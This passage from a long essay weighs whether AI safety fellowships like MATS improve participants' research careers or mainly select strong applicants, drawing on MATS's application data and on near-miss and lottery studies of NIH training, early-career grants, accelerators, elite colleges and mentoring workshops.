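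Everyone in the study had been admitted, and Brass and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what it can show about applicants. Range restriction may not fully explain the weak predictions, though. These programmes are less selective than MATS, taking about 700 of 1,800 applicants a year, and the alumni's grade averages ranged from 2.09 to 4.00. Comparing only the top and bottom fifths by grades or test scores didn't improve the predictions. Such measures are probably poor guides to who will become a good researcher.

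MATS's application data may be highly informative across the whole applicant pool and look weak only among fellows, or they may be weak everywhere. The measured qualities would produce a large selection effect only in the first case. We can't tell which is true from the data on fellows alone, and nobody has rated the applicants MATS rejected or followed their careers.

### Why the unexplained part isn't training

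R² concerns differences between fellows, and a programme can help everyone without changing those differences. So if applications explain a quarter of the variation in fellows' ratings, it doesn't follow that the programme explains the other three-quarters.

If four fellows would get ratings of 5, 6, 7 and 8 without training, and the programme improves each of them by one point, they get 6, 7, 8 and 9. The ratings vary as much as before, so R², the share of that variation explained by the applications, is the same as if the programme had improved nobody.

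The unexplained part has several other sources. A fellow may get on badly with a mentor or pick a project that turns out not to work. Mentors also have different standards, and their ratings are less detailed than the four categories suggest. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation across the four. Mentors may be giving similar marks in every category based on a general impression, though strong researchers may also be strong in all four.

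MATS also measures performance by having reviewers score the research plan that each fellow writes. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that these scores correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings (0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts) and had almost no relationship with whether fellows later published. If two groups of people who have seen a fellow's work at MATS can't agree on how good it is, there is little reason to expect an application form to predict either group's ratings well.

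Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, argues in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) that people in the field take rejections too seriously. Reviewers have little information and little time. Chan says reviewers in the first round of admissions to Berkeley's AI PhD are expected to spend about ten minutes on each application. Beth Barnes, who was running an evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center when Chan wrote, thought she had probably scored below the usual admission mark on the coding test for a machine learning bootcamp she attended.

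Chan also reportedly obtained one senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior researchers. The average rating changed by only 0.05 points on a ten-point scale, but the individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37. If those figures are right and the changes roughly follow a bell curve, nearly half of the ratings changed by more than a point. For comparison, the middle half of MATS's eighth cohort had average ratings between 6.6 and 7.8, a range of 1.2 points. Some of the junior researchers may really have become better or worse than expected, so not all of the change is error. But anyone making such judgements would find it hard to rank similar applicants correctly.

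A related argument is that if selection mattered much, ratings should have changed when MATS changed its admissions process. The ninth cohort was the first with partly central review, and MATS sees no clear jump in quality. The table in MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* is more ambiguous, because the share of fellows rated 8 or higher rose from 25% in the eighth cohort to 40% in the ninth. Different mentors did the rating, and they may judge fellows against the rest of the cohort, so I wouldn't conclude much from the ratings either way.

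### Predicting later publications

Publications are closer to the career outcomes fellowships aim for. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78 in four cohorts for predicting which fellows would have at least one publication. In the eighth and ninth cohorts, the strongest predictor was the reviewers' score for the applicant's previous publications.

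These AUCs are too optimistic, because MATS tested each model on the same people it had used to build it. The samples ranged from 21 to 87 fellows, and a model with several application features can fit 21 people quite well by chance. The lower bounds of the confidence intervals range from 0.54 to 0.59, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The ninth cohort had had around six months to publish, so only about one in seven fellows had done so, and the model for that cohort mostly predicts who publishes quickly.

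Even so, previous publications probably matter. Studies of whole careers find a strong link between early and later output. Times Higher Education's *Late blooming in STEM careers 'almost never happens'* (2026) describes a study of 320,564 scientists in which very few with low early output ever rose to the top. That study used ten years of each person's early work, far more than most MATS applicants have.

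If fellows who had published before MATS are the most likely to publish after it, they might have written some of their later papers without the programme. The same pattern could also arise if experienced researchers gain more from MATS, for example because they are better prepared to make full use of a good mentor.

### How alike are applicants near the cutoff?

The most promising comparison is between people just above and just below a programme's cutoff, provided they are similar. MATS has two relevant cutoffs. The composite determines who reaches the last stage, and the streams' rankings then determine who gets an offer and who is waitlisted.

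The composite score doesn't seem to divide people very sharply at the first cutoff. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* splits 575 last-stage applicants into tenths by score. Streams ranked 19%, 7%, 30%, 2% and 28% of applicants in the lowest five tenths, from the bottom up. The share then rises unevenly to 38% in the top tenth. MATS calls this a "strong floor" and proposes rejecting everyone below about the 30th or 40th percentile, arguing that they had no real chance. That cutoff would have removed 32 or 33 of the 130 people whom streams ranked.

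Some applicants reached the last stage by routes other than the composite. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that streams ranked 5 of the 14 applicants (36%) whom MATS advanced for excellent CodeSignal scores, and 13 of the 118 (11%) whom it added because a language model rated them a good fit for particular streams. The rate for everyone in the last stage was 19%. Neel Nanda, a mentor with a separate selection process, had trained 23 of the applicants. Nine of them had passed the second stage and 14 had failed it, but streams ranked about 56% of each group. Nanda may have ranked many of them himself, so this mostly shows that one mentor disagreed with the composite. Still, some people below the first cutoff were as attractive to mentors as many above it.

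The second cutoff is more interesting, because each of the 126 people with offers and the 63 on the waitlist was wanted by at least one stream. Some of the 63 probably missed out because a popular stream had few places. Streams also differ a great deal in what they look for, so an applicant at the bottom of one stream's list might well have been near the top of another's. In MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?*, the correlation between a stream's order of preference and the composite ranged from −0.60 to +0.88, although most streams had ranked ten people or fewer, and correlations in groups that small vary widely by chance.

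Mentors may nonetheless know things that the application scores don't capture. The joint Anthropic and OpenAI stream made offers to six people, who averaged 31.8 points on its five-hour exercise. The 80 people rejected after the exercise averaged 22.2. The two groups were much closer on the composite, at 2.87 and 2.72. An evaluator who had only the composite would have thought the groups fairly similar, while the exercise scores gave the stream's mentors good reason to think they differed.

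MATS hasn't compared the applications or later careers of the 126 and the 63. Performance among strong applicants is hard to predict, so the two groups' prospects probably overlap heavily, with those who got offers somewhat ahead on average. Comparing these two groups, instead of comparing fellows with all 2,077 people who didn't get an offer, would remove much of the selection effect, but probably not all of it.

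## Comparisons with applicants who narrowly missed a place

Researchers have long followed up applicants who narrowly missed a place on selective programmes. Nobody has published such a study of an alignment fellowship, but there are studies of research training, grants for young scientists, start-up accelerators and elite colleges. These programmes also choose people who would probably have done well anyway, so their evaluators have had to separate the effect of selection from the effect of the programme itself.

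### Regression discontinuity

A regression discontinuity study estimates a programme's effect by comparing the later outcomes of applicants who scored just above and just below a cutoff. It requires a programme that scores its applicants and admits those above the cutoff, and outcome data for both groups.

Suppose a fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone who gets at least 80. The figures in this table are invented, and each row covers the same number of people:

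| Score | Admitted | In the field two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 60–69 | No | 30% |
| 70–79 | No | 40% |
| 80–89 | Yes | 65% |
| 90–99 | Yes | 75% |

Overall, 70% of admitted applicants enter the field and 35% of rejected ones do, a gap of 35 percentage points. Comparing only the two middle rows reduces the gap to 25 percentage points. That is still too large to be the fellowship's effect, because applicants with scores in the 80s averaged ten points higher than those with scores in the 70s, and higher scores go with better outcomes on both sides of the cutoff.

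To remove this last difference, the researcher draws a line through the rejected applicants' results and extends it up to a score of 80, where it reaches 45%. A second line, through the admitted applicants' results, reaches 60% when extended down to 80. The jump between the two lines is the estimated effect of the programme, 15 points:

Effect at the cutoff = average Y₁ just above it − average Y₀ just below it

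In the earlier notation, Y₁ is a person's outcome with the programme and Y₀ is their outcome without it. Nobody can observe Y₀ for the fellows, so the method estimates it from the outcomes of people who scored slightly lower. This works if Y₀ changes smoothly with the score, so that someone with 80 would have done about as well without the programme as someone with 79.

The assumption can fail. A reviewer who knows the cutoff might raise a favourite applicant from 79 to 80, so the people just above the cutoff would include reviewers' favourites. Researchers check for this by comparing the backgrounds and numbers of people on each side, since a cluster just above the cutoff suggests that someone adjusted scores. Another benefit might also start at the same score. If employers saw a list of everyone who scored 80 or higher, the jump in outcomes at the cutoff would include the effect of the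 list.

In many programmes, scores don't fully determine who attends. Some applicants above the cutoff decline their places, and some below it get in by another route. A "fuzzy" regression discontinuity allows for this by dividing the jump in outcomes at the cutoff by the jump in attendance. If crossing the cutoff raises attendance from 10% to 85% and entry to the field by 9 percentage points, the estimated effect of attending is 9 ÷ 0.75 = 12 percentage points.

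The result holds only near the cutoff, so it is weak evidence about the strongest applicants. Researchers must also decide how far from the cutoff to look. Applicants within one point of it are very similar, but there may be only a handful of them. A wider range includes more people, but the estimate then depends more on whether the researchers have correctly fitted the lines relating scores to outcomes.

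### Waitlist comparisons

A waitlist comparison doesn't need scores. The researcher compares people on a programme's waitlist who eventually got a place with those who didn't. The admissions panel thought everyone on the waitlist was good enough to consider but not to admit straight away, so the two groups are far more alike than fellows and the average rejected applicant are.

Whether the comparison is fair depends on how people leave the waitlist. If an admitted applicant drops out and the programme needs a replacement with the same interests, luck plays a large part in who gets the place. If the programme calls people in order of merit, the stronger ones get in and some of the selection effect remains. People who accept a late offer may also be those who had no better plan.

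With either method, the comparison is with whatever the unsuccessful applicants did next, which may be a similar programme.

### Research training at the National Institutes of Health

The closest parallel to an alignment fellowship may be the Associate Training Program at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency. During the Vietnam War, the programme brought newly qualified doctors to the NIH campus for two to three years of research under a senior scientist. This counted as military service, so many doctors applied mainly to avoid the war.

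*Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) follows the careers of 3,075 men who reached the interview stage between 1965 and 1975, of whom 1,929 attended and 1,146 did not. The comparison was possible only because an archivist found the unsuccessful applicants' index cards in 2015.

Because the cards contain no scores for a regression discontinuity, Azoulay and colleagues estimated each doctor's chance of selection from his medical school, earlier publications and other records. They then reweighted the attenders and the rejected doctors until the two groups matched on those records, giving more weight to doctors who resembled the other group.

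| Outcome | Attended | Did not attend | Difference after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job after training was in research | 69% | 46% | 17 points |
| First job after training was in academia | 76% | 57% | 11 points |
| Average career publications | 77.8 | 37.3 | 68% more |
| Reached the research elite | 7.7% | 2.2% | Odds 1.8 times as high |

The research elite here means people with a Nobel Prize, membership of a national academy or one of two prestigious research awards. Before weighting, the attenders' odds of joining it were about 3.7 times as high as the other doctors', so much of that gap came from differences that were already visible when they applied. The gap in taking a first job in research was 23 points before weighting and 17 after.

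The paper's abstract describes attenders as "twice as likely" to choose a research-focused position. That appears to refer to odds (the number who did divided by the number who did not), which were 2.2 times as high for attenders after weighting. Attenders' probability of taking a research job was about 1.5 times that of the other doctors, even before weighting.

The design's weakness is that the interviewers may have noticed talent or determination that the records don't show. Azoulay and colleagues give several reasons to think this mattered less than one would expect. Former members of the selection committee recalled that it was hard to choose among such qualified applicants, few of whom had done any research. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought he was admitted because he had studied literature and his interviewer's wife, a poet, had complained that her husband's colleagues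 seldom talked about books.

In 1979 the Texas legislature made a medical school in Houston admit 50 students the school had rejected after interviews. They did about as well as their classmates in academic and clinical work, and were no more likely to drop out.

Even so, the 17-point estimate may partly reflect selection. The NIH scientists wanted people who would become researchers, and they met the applicants in person. If they were even slightly good at recognising such people, the true effect is smaller than 17 points.

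The programme seems to have trained its alumni as well as given them a credential. Basic science made up 20% of attenders' articles, compared with 10% of non-attenders', and attenders published more work that linked laboratory findings to the treatment of patients, which was the NIH's speciality. A credential seems unlikely to have changed the kind of research people did for decades, while training easily could have. Selection could still explain some of the difference, since people who liked laboratory work may have interviewed better.

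Doctors who stayed for three years or more published 106% more over their careers than non-attenders, while those who stayed for two years published 49% more. But after two years the NIH scientists knew whom they wanted to keep, so this comparison has the same selection problem as comparing fellows who continue into the MATS extension with those who don't.

### NIH postdoctoral fellowships

Studies of people who were already researchers have found smaller effects. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, analyzed all applications for NIH postdoctoral fellowships from 1980 to 2000. Using a regression discontinuity design, they estimated that a fellowship led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. An ordinary regression gave a similar estimate.

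There is some doubt about the discontinuity, however. In *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023) studied applicants for the same type of fellowship between 1996 and 2008 and judged the method unsuitable. Expert reviewers score each proposal, but NIH staff then consider the institute's priorities and may fund a proposal over one with a better score. If this happens often, there is no clear cutoff at which to look for a jump.

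Heggeness and colleagues matched fellows to unsuccessful applicants with similar scores and backgrounds. Fellowships raised the chance of winning a later NIH research award by 4.0 to 6.3 percentage points, and of winning a major grant to run an independent research project by 2.6 to 4.6 points. Matching cannot adjust for differences that the staff could see but the data do not record, so these figures could be somewhat too high.

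The modest effects make sense given the options open to unsuccessful applicants. Many could still work as postdoctoral researchers, paid from a mentor's grant, or improve their proposal and apply again. The fellowship gave its holders more independence and a respected award, but the alternative was often a similar job in a similar laboratory. For the Vietnam-era doctors, the alternative was more likely to be a career treating patients.

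### Grants for early-career scientists

Grants provide money and recognition but no course, cohort or mentor, so studies of grants help to show what money and recognition can do without training. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied a Dutch competition that awards €250,000 to recent PhDs. (The Matthew effect is the tendency of early success to bring more success.) The funder followed the scores strictly, so every winner had a higher score than every loser, which makes the competition unusually well suited to a regression discontinuity.

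Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers:

| Later outcome | Just missed | Just won |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Over the next eight years, the narrow winners also received about €180,000 more from other grants than the narrow losers did. The grant greatly improved people's careers, but there was no jump at the cutoff in publications, citations or the h-index, which combines the two.

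Narrow losers won fewer mid-career grants partly because fewer of them applied. About 25% of the narrow losers who applied won one (10 out of 40), compared with 44% of the narrow winners who applied (26 out of 59). If the winners had applied at their higher rate but succeeded only as often as the losers, about 15% of them would have won. So roughly 5 of the 16 extra percentage points came from applying more often, and the other 11 came from succeeding more often after applying. This split is rough because the people who chose to apply again may have differed between the two groups.

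A fellowship could raise its alumni's placement rate in the same way, by making them look better to employers and feel more confident, without making them better at research. This would be a training effect as the term is used here, but it would disappoint a funder who wanted better research.

The Dutch result also shows how displacement can distort a near-miss comparison. The number of professorships is limited, and some narrow winners may have taken posts that would otherwise have gone to narrow losers. Suppose that 50 of 100 people on each side of a cutoff would get jobs without a programme. With the programme, alumni take ten posts from people below the cutoff, so 60 of those above it and 40 of those below get jobs. The gap at the cutoff is 20 percentage points, but the programme raised its alumni's chance of getting a job by only 10 points on average, and the total number of people with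 jobs in the field is unchanged.

Vincent Traag of Leiden University led a much larger study, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, which covers 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Among all early-career applicants, 26% of those who won funding won a later grant from the same funder, compared with 15% of those who were rejected. Among applicants close to the cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the 11-point gap therefore came from differences between the applicants, and the remaining 2 points might have been due to chance.

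The larger study used a looser definition of the cutoff than the Dutch study, because most of the funders it examined did not follow scores strictly. It still suggests the Dutch effect is unusually large. It also found that previous winners did better mainly because they applied more often, and that reviewers did not give them higher scores.

If discouragement is part of the problem, it may be easy to fix. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, so that strong ones don't conclude they have no chance. Traag makes the same suggestion in an announcement by the Research on Research Institute, which ran the larger study.

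Some grants seem to have had no effect. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared winners of Russian grants in medicine with rejected applicants. Publications, citations and the number of people defending a higher doctoral dissertation increased no more among the winners than among the rejected applicants. The author then combined these results with similar studies from four other countries and found a small benefit, but attributed it to the winners having published more to begin with.

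### When the rejected seem to do better

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) appears to show that narrowly missing a grant can help a scientist's career. It examined scientists who applied early in their careers for the NIH's main research grant, worth about $1.3 million over five years, and compared 561 whose proposals scored just well enough with 623 whose proposals just missed. The two groups were similar beforehand on all ten characteristics measured, including past publications and citations.

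A near miss raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by about 12.6 percentage points over ten years. But those who stayed did better than the winners. Over the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. Wang and colleagues think failure may have taught people something or strengthened their resolve.

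This comparison includes only the winners and near-misses who stayed. The two groups were alike at the cutoff, but more of the near-misses left. If the weaker ones were more likely to leave, the average of those remaining would rise even if nobody had improved. A regression discontinuity doesn't solve this, because it depends on comparing everyone near the cutoff, not just those who remain ten years later.

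Wang and colleagues tried to correct for the problem by removing winners with many papers but few highly cited ones until the same share of each group remained. The near-misses were still ahead. This is a reasonable test, but it can fail, as an invented example shows.

Suppose there are 100 winners and 100 near-misses. Half of each group are strong researchers, and 20% of their papers become hits. The other half are weaker, and 10% of their papers become hits. Everyone writes the same number of papers, and neither winning nor losing changes the quality of anyone's papers.

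| Group | Who remains | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Near-misses | 40 strong | 20% |
| Winners | 30 strong, 30 weaker | 15% |
| Winners after removing 20 weaker ones | 30 strong, 10 weaker | 17.5% |

In this example, only strong near-misses carry on, while winners leave for reasons unrelated to their ability. Removing the weakest winners makes the groups the same size but doesn't bring back the strong winners who left, so the near-misses still appear to have benefited from failure.

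In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, Traag and colleagues found signs that something like this happens in practice. Near-misses who applied again had more highly cited work between the two applications than winners who applied again. The difference disappeared when they included everyone near the cutoff, whether or not they had applied again. But the near-misses' advantage did not appear over ten years at any of the funders, and one of the paper's peer reviewers thought that a single funder, in Austria, accounted for the five-year result.

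There is only weak evidence that a near miss makes people better researchers, and stronger evidence that it makes some of them leave. The same problem affects comparisons between the papers of former fellows and those of rejected applicants who work in AI safety. If only the best rejected applicants enter the field, a useful fellowship could look worthless or even harmful.

In the same study, near-misses who stayed received on average $270,000 less from the NIH than winners over the next five years. That gap was much smaller than the value of the grant they had missed, so many must have won another grant soon afterwards. In the five years after that, there was no clear difference in funding.

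### Start-up accelerators

Business accelerators are structured like fellowships. They take a cohort of young companies for a few months and give them some combination of money, office space, mentors and contacts. Start-Up Chile, a government programme, offers basic services to everyone it admits and the rest to only about a fifth of them, so researchers can study the two parts separately.

Each company gets about $40,000, without giving up any shares, and six months in a shared office. During their stay, companies can compete for a place in what the researchers call the entrepreneurship school. Its members meet staff, other founders and industry experts for 30 minutes each month to set goals and report progress. They also meet important visitors, represent the programme at public events and appear on its website.

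*The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) used a regression discontinuity at each stage. The first compared companies just above and below the admission cutoff, using data on 3,258 applicants, of whom 616 took part. It found no evidence that money and office space alone helped companies raise more funds, grow or survive.

The second comparison used 276 companies that had competed for places in the school, 59 of which got in. The school, together with the basic services, raised the probability of securing more finance by 21%. It roughly tripled the average amount raised, from $37,000 to $112,000, and doubled the average number of employees, from 0.9 to 1.8, within about five years.

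These effects are large for half an hour of advice a month, which suggests that the advice was not the whole explanation. The school's members were the programme's most visible companies, and investors may have taken their selection as a sign of quality. Introductions to useful people may also have helped. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee can separate the effect of the school from that of the money, but they cannot tell how much of the school's effect came from its teaching rather than its contacts and prestige.

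The sample is also small. The school had 59 companies, with fewer near the cutoff, so a handful of very successful ones could have strongly influenced the averages. The cutoff for the school was informal, and Leatherbee sat on the programme's advisory board. The finding that money and office space had no detectable effect is based on far more companies, but it too applies only to those that barely got in, and better companies might have benefited more from the $40,000.

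In *Do Accelerators Work? If So, How?*, Hallen, Cohen and Bingham (2020) compared companies that went through American accelerators with companies that narrowly missed a place, and interviewed participants. They concluded that accelerators can help, chiefly because founders learn from intensive consultation with mentors, customers and other founders. The prestige of admission appeared to matter less. Together with the Chilean results, this suggests that a programme's people matter more than its cash, though how they help remains unclear.

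### Elite colleges

Economists have argued for decades about how much elite colleges contribute to their graduates' high earnings. *Estimating the Payoff to Attending a More Selective College* (Dale and Krueger, 2002) compared students who had been accepted and rejected by similar sets of colleges but chose to attend different ones. If two students got into the same very selective college and the same less selective one, admissions officers presumably saw similar promise in them, even if one chose the less selective college.

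Students who attended the more selective college earned about the same, on average, as similar students who did not. Among students from poorer families, however, those who attended earned more. The main weakness of this comparison is that people who turn down a famous college are unusual and may have had a good reason, such as a scholarship or a better course elsewhere.

Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023), in *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, compared applicants who got into the eight Ivy League universities and four similar ones from a waitlist with applicants on the same waitlist who did not. They checked whether the colleges were choosing the stronger applicants by looking at the decisions of other elite colleges. Applicants who got in from one college's waitlist were no more likely to get into another elite college than those who did not, so the final choice seems to have had little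 to do with general merit.

Most of these students would have had good careers anyway, and attending one of these colleges instead of a leading public university had only a small effect on their average earnings, much as Dale and Krueger had found. But it raised their chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by about half and roughly tripled their chance of working at a prestigious firm.

The two studies are therefore compatible, even though one could cite the first to show that elite colleges hardly matter and the second to show that they matter a lot. Entry to AI safety is more like average earnings, so a fellowship could have little effect on entry but a large effect on who leads a research team or starts an organisation. But the college studies don't show that fellowships do this, and we would also expect good selection to produce a few exceptional alumni.

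### How far the results apply to alignment fellowships

The effects in these studies range from undetectable to large, and tend to be larger where the programme gave people something they could not easily get elsewhere. Research training changed the careers of doctors who might never have tried research, while postdoctoral fellowships made a modest difference to people who could often get similar jobs without them. In Chile, money and office space did little for companies unless they also had the school's contacts, advice and publicity.

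This pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven. The Yellow Berets study reports some of the largest effects on careers but has one of the weaker designs, because it depends on the researchers having measured everything important that the interviewers noticed. The Dutch study has a much cleaner cutoff and also found large effects on careers, even though the programme provided no training. Its results are a good reason to take seriously the possibility that fellowships work through credentials and confidence.

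The doctors spent two to three years at the NIH, while MATS fellows typically spend 12 weeks in the main programme. If the effect on research careers were proportional to time, 17 points for two years would become about 2 points for 12 weeks. There is no particular reason to expect that, and the first few weeks may matter most because that is when people meet their mentors and discover whether they like the work. The Chilean school had large effects with very little contact time. Still, the NIH results can't be used as a direct estimate of the effect of a summer of research.

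The two groups also differ in motivation. Many of the doctors wanted to avoid Vietnam and had no firm plans to do research, so the programme had plenty of room to change their minds. Most applicants to alignment fellowships already want to work on alignment, so a fellowship has less room to affect whether they enter the field.

Narrowly winning a place could matter less or more in AI safety than in academic research. Professorships and research grants are scarce, and in the Netherlands the gap in later funding between narrow winners and losers grew from about €40,000 after four years to €180,000 after eight. In a field that is adding jobs, someone who narrowly misses a fellowship may find another way in a year later, which would shrink the gap. Growth should also reduce displacement. But AI safety has few established qualifications, so a well-known fellowship might impress employers more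 than one extra award impresses a biomedical funder.

Rejected applicants to alignment fellowships can join another programme, teach themselves or try again. Azoulay and colleagues found that the NIH programme's effect on publications was smaller for later cohorts, and their preferred explanation is that good research training had become available elsewhere. As more alignment fellowships open, the measured effect of any one of them may also fall, even if its teaching does not get worse.

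## Studies that assigned places by lottery

Near-miss studies depend on an argument that people just above and just below a cutoff are alike, which a lottery makes unnecessary. If a programme has 200 qualified applicants for 100 places and draws names at random, nothing about the applicants influences who gets in, including talent, determination and qualities that nobody measured. In the notation used earlier, C (the share of attenders who would have entered the field anyway) and R (the share of non-attenders who enter it) are then equal on average, so the selection term C − R is zero and the gap between the two groups is the training effect.

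A lottery can still produce groups that differ by chance, especially if they are small. Suppose half of all applicants would enter the field without the programme. If the programme draws two groups of 30, the shares who would have entered anyway will differ by more than 13 percentage points in about one draw in three. With two groups of 300, they will differ by more than 4 points about as often.

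A lottery also doesn't control what people do after the draw. Some winners decline, and some losers apply again and get in or, as in a near-miss study, find a similar programme. Because people who decline a place may differ from those who accept one, researchers compare everyone who won with everyone who lost, whether or not they attended. This comparison gives the effect of an offer. Dividing that effect by the difference in attendance rates between the two groups gives the effect of attending, as in a fuzzy regression discontinuity.

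### Testing other methods against an experiment

*Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986) used a lottery to test the methods researchers rely on when places aren't assigned at random. In the mid-1970s, the American programme National Supported Work offered a guaranteed job for 9 to 18 months, with counselling, to people who had great trouble finding work. They included mothers on welfare, former drug addicts, ex-offenders and high-school dropouts. The organisers chose among qualified applicants at random.

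LaLonde compared 297 men who got a place with 425 who did not. In 1978, after the programme, the men with places earned $886 more on average. Among women on welfare, the 600 who got a place earned $851 more on average in 1979 than the 585 who did not.

LaLonde then set aside the men who had lost the lottery and compared the trainees with men in two national surveys, as an economist without an experiment might have done. One survey covered 2,493 heads of household and the other 15,992 men in the labour force.

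| Method | Household survey | Labour-force survey |
|---|---|---|
| Simple difference in 1978 earnings | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
| Adjusted for age, schooling and race | −$8,067 | −$4,416 |
| Difference in earnings growth since 1975 | +$425 | +$1,714 |
| Difference in growth, adjusted for age | −$749 | +$195 |
| Adjusted for all recorded characteristics | −$1,228 | −$805 |

The right answer was +$886. The simple differences were far off because the men in the household survey had earned about $19,000 in 1975, compared with $3,000 for the trainees. Comparing growth in earnings came much closer, but economists would have had good reason to distrust those figures. The trainees were younger, so their earnings would probably have risen faster anyway. Their earnings had also fallen shortly before they applied, and some of the later rise may have been a recovery from bad luck.

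One of the comparisons for women is more worrying, because a researcher could not have detected the error from the data. LaLonde selected 118 women from the household survey who had been on welfare in 1975 and were not working in early 1976. They had earned $937 in 1975, almost the same as the trainees' $895, yet every method gave an effect of about $3,000, more than three times the true one. A plausible explanation is that the trainees had all applied for a work programme, while many of the women in the survey may not have wanted a job. Earnings records don't show that difference, and a CV might not show a similar difference between people who apply to an alignment fellowship and people who don't.

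### Whether better matching solves the problem

In the 1990s, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba recovered LaLonde's data on men and seemed to fix the failure. They kept only men whose 1974 earnings were known, which left 185 trainees and 260 experimental controls. They used each man's recorded characteristics to estimate his chance of being in the programme, then compared trainees with survey men who had similar chances and discarded the survey men who resembled no trainee. The experimental estimate for the smaller experimental sample was $1,794, and their results were close to it.

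Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd replied that the success depended on the choice of sample, and they preferred to combine matching with a comparison of earnings growth. The experimental estimate also depends on the sample. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) lists benchmarks of $886, $1,794 and $2,748 for three versions of the male data.

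*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) applied a range of modern estimators to the same data. With Dehejia and Wahba's trainees and the labour-force survey, several came close to the experimental estimate of $1,794. With the same trainees and the household survey, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. With LaLonde's original sample of men, most of the estimates were negative.

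Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test, estimating the training's "effect" on men's earnings in 1975, which it could not have changed because it had not yet begun. The experimental groups showed no real difference, but every method that used the surveys found a large negative effect, even after matching on the other characteristics. Imbens and Xu conclude that the well-known success with the labour-force survey may have given researchers "a false sense of confidence". Modern methods give similar estimates once the two groups overlap, but those estimates can all be wrong if something unmeasured affects both who joins and how they do later.

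Matching can work when the records are good enough. Imbens and Xu also examined Massachusetts lottery players. They had six years of earnings records from before the prize, and those data passed the placebo test easily.

This is strong evidence against comparing fellows with machine learning graduates in general or with people on a mailing list, but weaker evidence against comparing them with rejected applicants, who also wanted a place and applied in the same year. An evaluator using rejected applicants could run a placebo test by leaving earlier publications out of the matching, then checking whether fellows and matched applicants had published equally often before they applied.

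### Mentoring workshops for economists

Of the programs in these experiments, CeMENT admits people most like those in a research fellowship. It is a two-day mentoring workshop for women in junior academic jobs, run by the American Economic Association's committee on women in the profession. Groups of four or five women in the same field meet one or two senior economists, spend about an hour on each participant's paper, and attend panels on publishing, grants and tenure. For six workshops between 2004 and 2014, the committee chose participants at random from the qualified applicants in each field.

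In *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (2010), Blau, Currie and colleagues followed 126 participants and 91 controls from the first three workshops. Five-year results were available only for the 79 women who applied in 2004. Participants had about three more publications than controls, though the margin of error runs from almost none to nearly six. They were also 25 percentage points more likely to have published in a top journal.

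A small lottery can produce unequal groups by chance. In the second workshop's lottery, every applicant from a top-ten department won a place. Across the first two workshops, participants were 20 percentage points more likely than controls to have a top publication after three years. When Blau and colleagues adjusted for earlier top publications and jobs at top departments, the difference fell to 9 points.

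The careers of these women are more informative because the follow-up is longer and covers all six workshops. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) traced 202 women who had drawn a place and 163 who had not, 4 to 14 years later.

| Outcome in 2018 | Average for all the women | Effect of attending |
|---|---|---|
| Tenured or on track for tenure | 74% | +11 points |
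| Tenured anywhere | 55% | −5 points, possibly chance |
| Tenured at a top-50 department | 13% | +9 points |
| Tenured at an unranked department | 19% | −12 points |
| Last job outside academia | 23% | −10 points, weak evidence |

The workshops apparently kept women in academia and moved some of them to better departments, without raising the share who had tenure. An evaluator who looked only at tenure would have concluded that the workshops had no effect.

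These are estimates of the effect of attending, which differs from the effect of winning a place because 28 of the 163 controls applied again and got into a later workshop. If everyone who drew a place attended, their attendance rate was 83 percentage points higher than the controls', so a gap of about 9 points in the share holding a tenure-track job implies an effect of about 11 points. A fellowship that held a lottery would also have controls who got in later, since about a quarter of MATS applicants have applied before.

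Two days seems like very little time to produce effects this large. The margin of error for the effect on top-50 tenure runs from about 1 to 17 points, and Ginther and colleagues tested nine job outcomes, so the true effect may well be smaller than 9 points. But the lottery rules out the usual explanation, that the committee picked the women who were going to succeed anyway.

CeMENT also helps distinguish between the ways a programme might work. It did not pay participants to take time off for research. The committee told applicants that it had drawn the places at random, so getting one was no sign of merit, although an employer who saw the workshop on a CV might not have known that. The most likely explanations for the workshop's effects are therefore advice, encouragement and contacts.

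Ginther and Na (2020), in *Does Mentoring Increase the Collaboration Networks of Female Economists?*, studied 512 women from eight rounds of applications to a mentoring workshop. They found that attending added about three co-authors before tenure. Hardly any of these came from the workshop itself, as only 20 of 3,161 papers were written with a mentor or another participant in the same workshop. Ginther and Na think participants learned how to build a network.

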